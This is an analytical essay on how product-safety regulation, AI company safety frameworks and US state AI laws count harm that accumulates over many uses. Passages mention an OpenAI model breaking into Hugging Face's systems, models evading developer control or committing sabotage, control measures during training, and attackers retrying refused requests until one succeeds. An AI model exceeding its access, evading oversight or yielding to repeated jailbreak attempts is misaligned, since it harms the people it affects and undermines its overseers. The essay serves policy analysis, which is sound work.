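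The government missed it too. After failures of Firestone tyres killed 238 people in the United States, mostly in the 1990s, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to send regulators early data on deaths and injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore had some warning. In 2007 one of its officials proposed investigating the airbags, but a panel decided that the cars did not stand out from similar models.

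Simple arithmetic shows how that could happen. Suppose the recalled cars spent an average of seven years on the road and covered 12,000 miles a year. At the US average of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, around 2,400 people would have died in crashes involving those cars anyway. The switch would have raised the total by only about 5%. The deaths it caused, like rofecoxib's extra heart attacks, were hard to distinguish from the much larger number with other causes.

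The hourly rate would not have looked alarming either. At an average of 30 miles an hour, those cars ran for 7.3 billion hours, so the switch caused about 17 deaths per billion hours. The strictest hardware limit in ISO 26262 is 10 failures per billion hours. That limit counts hardware failures rather than deaths, but the comparison shows how a rate that seems tiny to an engineer can mean more than 100 deaths once a company has sold millions of cars.

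### How consumer law treats the number sold

Under the U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards*, a defect is a substantial hazard if it creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. That depends partly on how many defective units have reached the market, along with other factors such as how serious the danger is. A company that has sold 50 million toasters therefore can't dismiss a fault just because it is unlikely to hurt any one buyer. If the company knowingly breaks the law, the number sold is also one of the factors that help determine the fine, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). But the definition contains no formula or threshold, so a company can't calculate in advance how many defective units would make a fault a substantial hazard.

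European authorities first rate the danger to one user, then consider sales. The guidelines in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019) give the example of a weak hammer whose head has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking during the hammer's life. If it does, there is a 1 in 10 chance that a piece hits the user's upper body. A piece that hits the upper body has a 1 in 3 chance of hitting the head, and a piece that hits the head has a 1 in 20 chance of hitting an eye. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 6,000 chance that the user loses the sight of one eye. The rating is the same whether 6,000 hammers are sold, blinding one person in one eye on average, or 6 million are sold, blinding 1,000 people in one eye.

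The Commission says that this probability should not reflect the millions of items on the market. Authorities consider the number of users when they decide what to do. If many people use a product, even a single risk below the "serious" level may require quick action.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) sets newer criteria, which have applied since December 13, 2024. They again combine the severity of the harm with its probability over the product's foreseeable lifetime. The table shows the ratings for a harm that could be fatal and the number of deaths at each rating if every such accident killed one person.

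| Chance of a fatal accident in the product's lifetime | Rating | Deaths if 10,000 sold | Deaths if 10 million sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Serious | more than 1 | more than 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | High | 0.1 to 1 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Medium | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| Below 1 in a million | Low | below 0.01 | below 10 |

The GM switch would rate as "high" but not "serious" by this table alone, despite 124 deaths. But authorities may presume a risk is serious if a product is likely to cause severe or fatal harm and users can't reasonably protect themselves, which would plausibly apply to a hidden fault in a switch. The 2024 criteria do not repeat the advice about the number of users, though authorities must still report how many items a notification covers, if they know.

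Leaving sales out of the rating makes sense, because if authorities rated products by total deaths, they might ignore a lethal heater that had sold only 500 units. Rating the danger to each user protects those 500 buyers, and authorities can then use the number sold to decide how urgently to act. But if a product is rated "low", they may never consider how many were sold.

Measuring risk over a product's lifetime also prevents the mistake of rating a product by the risk of a single use. One interaction with the imaginary chatbot has a 1 in 10 million chance of leading to a serious injury, which would rate as "low" however severe the injury. Over a year of use, the chance is 1 in 2,740, which would rate as "high" if the injury put someone in hospital and impaired them for more than six months, and "serious" if it could be fatal.

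European authorities usually take the worst way a product can hurt people as its overall risk, rather than adding up all the ways. In its 2019 guidelines, the European Commission argues that an assessor could invent hundreds of scenarios, so a sum could grow "endlessly". That warning is sensible for rough estimates that err on the side of caution. But splitting one accident into ten versions should also divide its probability among them, so a careful sum would not grow without limit.

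Adding up the risks makes little difference for a hammer, which can injure people in only a few ways, but it would matter more for a product with many. If a product could kill its user in 30 separate ways, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance, each risk would rate as "high". The combined chance would be about 1 in 670, well into the "serious" range. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by dividing one limit on total risk among about 100 failure conditions.

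### Ford's memo

The most notorious calculation of this kind is in a 1973 Ford memo. In the popular story, Ford calculated that compensating burned customers would be cheaper than fixing the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could burst if the car was hit from behind. The story spread after Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of selling the car even though its engineers had found the problem in crash tests. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) published the memo's figures.

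| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The figures are real, but they come from a memo Ford wrote for NHTSA to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks. The memo concerned cars that roll over, not the Pinto's rear fuel tank, and it covered the cars and light trucks that all manufacturers sold in the United States. The dollar values stood for the cost of deaths and injuries to society, not what Ford expected to pay in lawsuits, and the $200,000 for a death came from NHTSA.

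Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected the popular story in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. He also put deaths from fires after rear-end collisions at 27, according to WardsAuto, while Mother Jones had given a "conservative" estimate of 500. His figure matches government data. *Ford Pinto* reports that NHTSA knew of 38 rear-end collisions in which a Pinto's tank had leaked or caught fire, with 27 deaths and 24 other burn injuries. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, cites 26 deaths from fire in the agency's May 1978 report. These are only the cases the agency knew about, so the true number could be higher.

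Schwartz's correction doesn't mean the Pinto was safe. NHTSA pushed Ford into a recall after the car failed a 35-mph crash test, though most small cars of the time would have failed it too.

The memo first counts the total harm and then sets how much to pay to prevent it. The count is useful whatever one thinks of the price. The 180 deaths amounted to one for every 69,000 vehicles, so the risk would have seemed negligible to anyone who looked at a single car.

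The change would have been worth its cost if a life had been valued at more than about $689,000. The US Department of Transportation now uses a value above $13 million, which is nearly $2 million in 1973 prices. At that value, preventing the same 180 deaths would have been worth more than twice the cost of the change. Someone could reject this approach and argue that a carmaker owes its customers a safe fuel system at almost any price, but they would still need to estimate how many people the fault would kill.

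The count of harms prevented can also be wrong. The fuel-system standard that eventually took effect covered more kinds of crash than the memo did. It prevented about 400 deaths, 520 serious injuries and 6,500 fires a year, and it cost drivers $8.50 a car. At the memo's values, those benefits come to about $119 million a year, compared with a cost of $94 million for 11 million cars. The wider standard was therefore worth having even with a life valued at only $200,000.

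GM made the opposite mistake by leaving deaths out of its decision about a faulty ignition switch. Its staff turned down a fix in 2005 because they saw no business case for it, but they were comparing the cost with the annoyance of a stalled engine. A better switch would have cost about 57 cents more per car, according to documents that members of Congress discussed in 2014. That is $1.5 million for all 2.6 million cars, or about $12,000 for each of the 124 deaths, so almost any price on a life would have justified the better switch.

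### What carries over to AI

Working down from a total would also suit AI well. A developer or regulator could choose the most deaths or serious injuries it would tolerate in a year, divide that number among the kinds of harm a model can cause, and work out a limit for each interaction. The total should be a fixed number per year rather than a rate per interaction, because AI use grows much faster than air traffic. Traffic through Google's API more than quadrupled in a year. If the number of interactions grew in proportion, a fixed limit per interaction would have allowed more than four times as much harm by the end of that year.

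The starting number would be harder to choose for chatbots than it was for Concorde. British regulators could look up how often aircraft crashed and require a new one to crash no more often. Nobody has measured how many people chatbots injure, so a regulator would need another baseline, such as the harm people suffer when they get advice from friends or search engines.

The method of calculating a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts mostly does not carry over to language models. Engineers know how quickly a pump wears out from millions of hours of use. A language model doesn't wear out but fails because of what somebody typed, so its failure rate changes when its users do. Its faults are closer to systematic failures, which the limits on hardware failure rates for cars do not cover.

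Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards is also risky. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 uses, and a filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a harmful answer reaches the user once in 10 million uses. But if the filter is a similar model with the same blind spots, it might miss half of the model's harmful answers, and one would reach the user every 20,000 uses.

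Aircraft makers don't add up component failure rates to claim that their software meets aviation's one-in-a-billion standard, so an AI company that did this would be claiming more than they do. Aviation's software procedures offer AI companies only limited help, because they require engineers to specify what each part of a program should do and check that it does it, and nobody can write such a specification for every answer a chatbot might give.

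Aircraft designs also last long enough for experience to accumulate. An airliner may fly for 30 years, and a maker that modifies one has to work out how the change affects the original safety assessment. AI companies replace their models within months and can't assume that one model's good record carries over to the next.

The rule against single failures may be easier to borrow because it doesn't require a failure rate. One bad decision by an AI agent should not be enough to delete a company's customer records. The company could require a person's approval for deletions, keep a backup that the agent can't reach, or both. Either would help even if nobody knew whether the agent made that mistake once in 1,000 tasks or once in a billion.

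## Do AI companies' safety frameworks count accumulated harm?

Safety frameworks, the policies companies publish for managing severe AI risks, mostly don't count accumulated harm. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks address catastrophes, such as a biological attack or sabotage by an AI system. Neither sets a limit on how many people a model may injure in a year of ordinary use.

The frameworks mainly set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. A risk threshold would instead limit the probability or expected amount of harm, as aviation's one-in-a-billion rule does. Capability thresholds suit harms that only a very able model can cause. But the imaginary chatbot injures 100 people a day through its mistakes, and a more able model might make fewer of them. The number of injuries also depends on how many people use the model, so a mediocre model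 with a billion users could easily cause more than a brilliant one with a thousand.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, covers catastrophic risk, by which Anthropic means the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A chatbot that seriously injured 36,500 people a year wouldn't destabilise global systems, so it would fall outside the policy.

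The policy has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What would cross it |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | A model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential |
| New chemical or biological weapons | A model that can replace the few experts able to develop weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19 |
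| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A system that people rely on heavily, with access to sensitive assets, that could plausibly commit sabotage and make a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | A model that can do the work of large, top-tier research teams or dramatically speed it up |

Anthropic calls these "capability or usage" thresholds, and the one for misaligned AI depends partly on usage. In that threshold, "usage" means how heavily people rely on a system and what it can access, not how many conversations it has.

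For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individual users and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This test could apply to each user separately or to all users together, and only the second reading takes account of volume. Suppose 10,000 people a year try to make such a weapon, and a model raises each one's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. The model passes on the first reading because no individual has become significantly more dangerous, but it fails badly on the second because we would expect one extra catastrophe a year.

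Anthropic treats wide access as a source of danger, at least when the potential harm is catastrophic. In May 2025, it narrowed the list of insiders against whom it had to protect its models from theft. It explained that its main worry about weapons was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak that works on every request was more likely to lead to this than theft was. It also said that only a few employees might be able to steal a model anyway.

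The policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Each report must assess every threat separately and the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that overall risk. The policy requires only "reasoning and conclusions", so a verbal judgement that the overall risk is low would satisfy it, even though Anthropic (2026) said when it introduced the reports that they "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

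These reports could cover growth in use, because Anthropic promises to discuss any other considerations that matter to its analysis. The policy requires an extra analysis between reports when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, but not when the number of users doubles. That growth would not be covered until the next report.

Anthropic writes that it aims to make sure "the benefits of our models exceed their costs" for the world at large. Taken literally, those costs would include every wrong drug dose the models cause. The Risk Reports, however, compare only catastrophic risks with benefits to the world in general. Suppose a model saves 10 million people an hour each month and misleads 50,000 others into decisions they regret. A report could count the saved hours and leave out the bad decisions, because none of them is a catastrophe. A fair comparison would either include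 everyday effects in both the risks and the benefits or exclude them from both.

Earlier versions of the policy promised more, though not about accumulated harm. Before version 3.0, published in February 2026, Anthropic had committed to reducing the absolute risk of its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be right for a race to build dangerous new abilities, but it is a weaker reason for accepting everyday harm, since a company can usually make its chatbot give safer advice about medicines without pausing development.

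### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe" harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single event. The imaginary chatbot would injure 2,000 people in 20 days, so if its injuries count as grave, it would reach OpenAI's threshold within a month.

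However, OpenAI closely tracks an area of risk only if it passes five tests, which the company based partly on Meta's safety framework. Here is how the injuries caused by the chatbot would probably do on each test.

| Test | What OpenAI requires, in short | 36,500 separate injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the AI to severe harm | Pass, if somebody can trace the injuries |
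| Measurable | Tests of ability that closely track the potential for harm | Probably fail, because the injuries come from mistakes |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Pass, if added together |
| Net new | Impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Unclear, since people got bad advice online in 2021 too |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Fail, if added together |

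Harm that accumulates slowly can't easily pass both the severity test and the "instantaneous or irremediable" test. A single death is immediate and irreversible, but not severe enough. Thousands of deaths over a year are severe enough, but they don't happen at once, and the company could prevent further deaths by withdrawing the model, as OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The harm from rofecoxib would also have had trouble passing both tests. The drug may have caused tens of thousands of heart attacks, but they were spread over five years, and Merck could prevent more by taking it off the market.

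OpenAI seems to have meant "irremediable" to cover less than every harm that includes deaths, although the wording allows the broader reading because nothing can remedy a death. On that reading, nearly every fatal product defect would qualify, and the test would exclude very little. The areas OpenAI chose also suggest a narrower meaning: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

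Cybersecurity is an exception, because OpenAI does worry about many separate harms there. It lists the danger that a model could automate existing cyberattacks and increase their volume. If an average attack cost its victim $100,000, two million attacks would do $200 billion of damage, and most of the victims would never make the news. OpenAI also describes the danger of weapons partly as an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks. It seems willing to add up the harms that attackers cause, but it does not do the same for ordinary mistakes.

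OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also excludes persuasion, which the original version, from December 2023, tracked as a risk. OpenAI dropped it in 2025, explaining that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The company still bans using its products to manipulate political views, and said it would continue to study persuasion and investigate misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society has to respond too, but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

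I think he is right about that, but restoring the old category would not have helped much with accumulated harm. The category's highest threshold was a model that could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests. A chatbot that moved 100 million people by a third of a point on a 100-point scale would fall far below that threshold.

When OpenAI must reassess a model depends little on how many people use it. The framework applies to new or updated deployments that might plausibly cross a capability threshold, such as a new frontier model or a significant change like releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) so that anyone can run it. Growing from 700 million weekly users to 1.2 billion would not, by itself, make the same model more capable.

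### What OpenAI has added since

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The new document covers risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths, or at least $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Fifty deaths is a much lower threshold than thousands, but the limit to a single incident matters more for accumulated harm. This wording would not cover a model that contributed to 5,000 deaths in 5,000 separate conversations. However, OpenAI writes that its definition "includes" such incidents, which leaves it room to consider other severe harms.

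OpenAI says it takes account of "the scale and probability of harm" when it decides whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. This is the closest its safety framework comes to considering expected harm. Multiplying the two would give an expected amount of harm, which the company could compare with a limit, but the framework gives no such limit. The assessment mainly uses tiers of ability, such as whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon.

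In this document OpenAI returns to manipulation, having dropped persuasion from the other one. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other deliberate campaigns. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That seems sensible for slight effects, which no test of a few thousand prompts could pick up. But monitoring that looks only for deliberate campaigns would miss a model that slightly favoured one side of an argument in millions of answers, because there would be no campaign to detect or user to ban.

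In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise its Preparedness Framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: an OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there was early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI planned to release, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

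The changes announced that day are meant to keep powerful models under control during training. OpenAI described stronger isolation from the internet, closer monitoring and more evidence that models behave as intended. None of these measures addresses harm from everyday conversations.

OpenAI kept using the old thresholds while it worked on the new approach. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, it placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI said it was still building towards such arguments and writing a framework for these practices.

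OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, gives a fuller account and divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. In the heading for public release, OpenAI promises protection against misuse and misalignment "at scale". According to a detailed Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), scale means that the number and variety of users, tasks and settings grow quickly, and that some users will try to cause harm.

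After releasing a model, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for people involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or the copying of its models, and for misaligned behaviour by the models. It can combine information from several accounts, which would help it find accumulated harm, since a pattern of slightly bad medical advice may be visible only across thousands of conversations. But 日本時事新聞 does not list medical advice among the targets.

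OpenAI does treat volume as a danger in its own research. It controls training strictly partly because models take huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually. In one project, 10,000 agents worked on a single mathematical problem. If each agent took 1,000 actions, and one action in a million broke the rules, we would expect ten violations. The same reasoning applies to a billion conversations a day.

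### A limit on answers and an allowance for small deployments

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind explicitly accepts that a small or private deployment may pose less risk than a large public one. This must be true of most harms, if only because fewer people can misuse the model or be misled by it. By the same logic, a company that relaxes its precautions for small deployments should give a model with a billion users stronger safeguards than an equally capable model with a million.

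In its August 2025 framework, Elon Musk's company xAI said that its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as questions about making chemical or biological weapons. This limit on the failure rate is closer to a risk threshold than a description of a model's abilities is, but it doesn't change with the number of requests.

| Restricted requests a day | Answers a day at the limit |
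|---|---|
| 100 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 |

Someone who is refused can also ask again. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 20 chance of success, 14 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, because some wordings work much better than others, so a patient attacker could have better odds.

### The companies' case for a narrow scope

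OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. Anthropic similarly wants to keep its policy focused on its most important measures against catastrophe. It says it deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

Simple arithmetic can support a narrow focus on catastrophe. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 10 million people, and that its everyday mistakes kill 5,000 people a year. The attack accounts for 100,000 expected deaths a year, 20 times as many as the mistakes, so it deserves most of the attention. But if the chance of the attack is only 0.01%, it accounts for 1,000 expected deaths a year, and the everyday mistakes are the bigger problem. The two are equal at 0.05%. These numbers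 are made up, and neither framework contains real ones, so an outsider can't check whether the narrow focus is justified.

A better argument for the narrow scope is that companies can learn from everyday harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a medicine, someone may notice, and the company can correct the model within days. Correcting a model after it has helped cause a pandemic would not stop the pandemic. It therefore makes sense to demand more proof of safety before release for catastrophic risks, and to rely more on monitoring for everyday ones.

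Everyday harms get addressed only if somebody is looking for them and has the power to act on them. Within their frameworks, companies have set up many oversight procedures for catastrophic risk. Anthropic has an officer responsible for carrying out its policy, shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and commissions an outside review of its procedures about once a year. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Another team may give careful attention to a harm that falls outside the framework, but the framework doesn't require anybody to approve or explain it.

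### What the other teams publish

Usage policies do the least to address accumulated harm. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, set expectations for how people use its products, and people who break the rules may lose access. Such rules help against fraud and harassment. But someone who asks about a rash and is falsely reassured has broken no rules, so stricter enforcement would not help them.

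The companies' research covers accumulated harm much better than their safety frameworks do. It includes Anthropic's study of disempowerment in Claude's conversations, OpenAI's figures on signs of distress among ChatGPT users, and OpenAI's forecasts of bad replies from unreleased models. OpenAI's *Safety* page also lists a community safety report from October 30, 2026, published with new protections for teenagers. These companies do pay attention to harms short of a catastrophe, and some of their measurements are better than anything regulators have.

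There is no limit to compare the measurements with. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after forecasting that 0.07% of its replies would contain disallowed sexual content. The release may have been reasonable, since other safeguards block some of those replies. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether 0.07% was close to the most the company would accept or whether it would have accepted 0.5% too. Under the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, the company may not sell a model that reaches the "High" level of ability in biology until the model has safeguards that the company judges sufficient.

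Companies also choose when to publish their measurements. OpenAI's figures on psychosis, for example, are more than a year old. If Anthropic repeated its study every three months and put the results in its Risk Reports, outsiders could see whether the rate was falling faster than use was growing. The first study needed only a week of conversations, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to repeating it.

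### Four things to add up

The most obvious way to count accumulated harm is to add up the harm from every use of one model. A company could also add up different kinds of harm, or the harm from different models or different companies' products. The frameworks handle these totals very differently.

| Added together | Made-up example | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of one model | 100 injuries a day make 36,500 a year | Requires no count | Considers scale but requires no count |
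| Kinds of harm | 30 kinds of fatal mistake, with 100 deaths a year from each, make 3,000 deaths | Assesses overall catastrophic risk | Mainly judges each category separately |
| Models | Three models on sale, with 1,000 deaths a year from each, make 3,000 deaths | Covers all its public models in each Risk Report | Judges each deployment that might cross a threshold |
| Companies | Ten companies, with 400 deaths a year from each, make 4,000 deaths | Makes recommendations for the whole industry | Treats other companies' models as part of the baseline |

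It is easy to add up one kind of harm across all uses of a model and forget to add the different kinds together. In the example of 30 fatal mistakes, one team might count the deaths from wrong drug doses over a whole year and arrive at 100, which is well short of "thousands". Other teams might find 100 deaths from bad electrical advice and 100 from mushrooms that the model said were safe to eat. Every team has multiplied the rate by the volume correctly, but if nobody adds their results together, the company will conclude that it has 30 small problems when its model kills 3,000 people a year.

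Companies usually assess one risk at a time, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi and colleagues, lists combining the results as an unsolved problem. One difficulty is how to add a death to a stolen password or a divorce. Anthropic's overall assessment is a step towards a combined judgement, but it covers only catastrophic risks. For everyday harms, a company could avoid most of this problem of adding unlike harms by keeping separate totals for deaths, serious injuries and financial losses. It would still have to watch for double counting, since one conversation can cause both an injury and a hospital bill.

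Probabilities add up across categories too. Suppose a company accepts a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe from each of four independent causes. Its total chance of catastrophe is then 3.9% a year, which it might have rejected if someone had proposed that number at the start. With ten such companies, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 33%.

Competition makes the combined risk from all companies harder to control. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its own. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, publicly acknowledge the change, remain more protective than the other developer and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These are real restrictions, but ten companies could each in turn decide that adding 3% to the overall risk was not meaningful,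 and together they would raise it by 34%.

Anthropic has a partial safeguard against this. It promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If the comparison with competitors is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and an independent trust must approve the Risk Report. The safeguard covers only catastrophic risks. A company could defend a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice by pointing out that its rivals' chatbots did the same, and no framework would require anyone to approve that defense.

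### Limits on expected harm

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that companies should start by deciding how much risk is too much. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the probability of a certain amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than starting from a model's capabilities, which matter mainly because of the harm they may lead to. Their main reservation is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, so they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mostly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

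Suppose a company will accept at most ten expected deaths a year from biological attacks that its model makes possible. It estimates that 200 people try such an attack each year and that a successful one kills 1,000. If the model raises each attacker's chance of success by u, the expected number of extra deaths is

200 × u × 1,000

Setting this equal to 10 gives u = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. The company can then ask which abilities would give an attacker that much help, and set its capability threshold just below them.

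The calculation now includes the number of potential attackers. If the model became popular enough that 2,000 of them used it, the largest acceptable increase in each one's chance of success would fall to 1 in 200,000. A capability threshold that isn't tied to a risk threshold doesn't change as more attackers use the model.

The example also shows why Koessler and colleagues don't want companies to rely on such numbers alone. By the rule of three, a trial would need 60,000 participants, with no successes, to show that the chance of success was below 1 in 20,000. The 200 attackers and the 1,000 deaths are also guesses. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten, the result could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, and a company that wanted to release its model could probably find defensible inputs to justify the release.

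This objection is much weaker for everyday harm. Anthropic has counted conversations that could seriously distort a user's view of reality, and OpenAI has compared its forecasts with real use, whereas nobody can count biological attacks that haven't happened. Limits on expected harm would therefore be easiest to apply to the harms the frameworks leave out.

A company could start by limiting the number of bad conversations, even before anyone knows how many of them lead to injury. Anthropic's rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 28 million conversations a year with severe potential for reality distortion, at an assumed 100 million conversations a day. If a company with that much use set a limit of 10 million a year, it would have to reduce the rate to 1 in 3,650, or to 1 in 7,300 if use doubled.

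| Conversations a day | Rate that keeps the total at 10 million a year |
|---|---|
| 50 million | 1 in 1,825 |
| 100 million | 1 in 3,650 |
| 200 million | 1 in 7,300 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 36,500 |

A limit like this would work only if the counting method stayed the same, because a company could otherwise meet it by making its automatic judge more lenient, perhaps unintentionally. Outsiders would also need to check a sample of the judge's decisions, because at a rate of 1 in 36,500, even very rare false alarms could make up most of the total.

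A more serious objection is that a fixed limit on total harm penalises companies for gaining users. If a chatbot does its users more good than harm, turning people away to stay under the limit would make them worse off, and they might go to a competitor with a higher rate of harm. Counting only the harm that AI adds, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends, would partly answer this objection, because serving people who would otherwise have used a more harmful chatbot adds no harm.

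A separate limit for each company would also reward splitting up. If each company were allowed 10 million bad conversations a year, ten companies with 100 million conversations a day each could together have 100 million bad ones, while a single company with the same total number of conversations could have only 10 million. The limit would have to apply to the whole industry, with a share for each company, and no company can impose such a limit on its rivals. Koessler and colleagues similarly think, for different reasons, that governments rather than AI companies should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

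## Do AI laws count accumulated harm?

The main American laws on advanced AI do not count accumulated harm, because they define a catastrophe as a single incident. The European Union's AI Act has broader definitions, which could include harm from many separate conversations, but it gives no method for adding that harm up. People who believe a chatbot injured them can sue, and dozens of American lawsuits are under way, but each plaintiff has to prove their own case.

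### Sixty deaths in 60 conversations

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things:

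- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

Suppose a chatbot recommends a wrong dose of medicine to 60 people in unrelated conversations, and all of them die. More than 50 people have died, but in 60 separate incidents with one death each.

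An official analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), applies "single incident" to both deaths and property damage. A lawyer might argue that the phrase applies only to property damage, because it comes straight after those words. A better argument is that a faulty update caused all 60 deaths, and that the update was the incident. SB 53 does not define "incident", so a court might accept this. The deaths would still not be covered, because bad medical advice is not on the definition's list.

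| Made-up event | Single incident? | On the list? | Catastrophic under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps one person release a nerve agent that kills 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model helps six people who don't know each other, and each kills 10 | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| A faulty update gives 60 people the same fatal dose | Arguable | No | No |
| A chatbot gives 60 people different fatal doses over a year | No | No | No |

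The imaginary chatbot's 36,500 injuries a year would fall outside the definition too, and so would ten times as many.

The reporting rules have the same gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. A single injury is enough to require a report if it results from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control over the model. But a wrong dose involves neither, so developers would not have to report the 60 deaths.

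From January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but the summary will count only the reportable kinds. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders won't be able to make their own count.

Another Californian law, SB 243, comes closer to counting accumulated harm. Passed in 2025, it covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs. From July 2027, their operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, totaled across all conversations. The total will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users were in distress or that the chatbot had become better at noticing it.

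### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), matches California's almost word for word, including the requirement that the harm come from a single incident.

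New York is already preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Registration for large developers has opened, and Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The state will not start producing anonymised yearly summaries of incidents until 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

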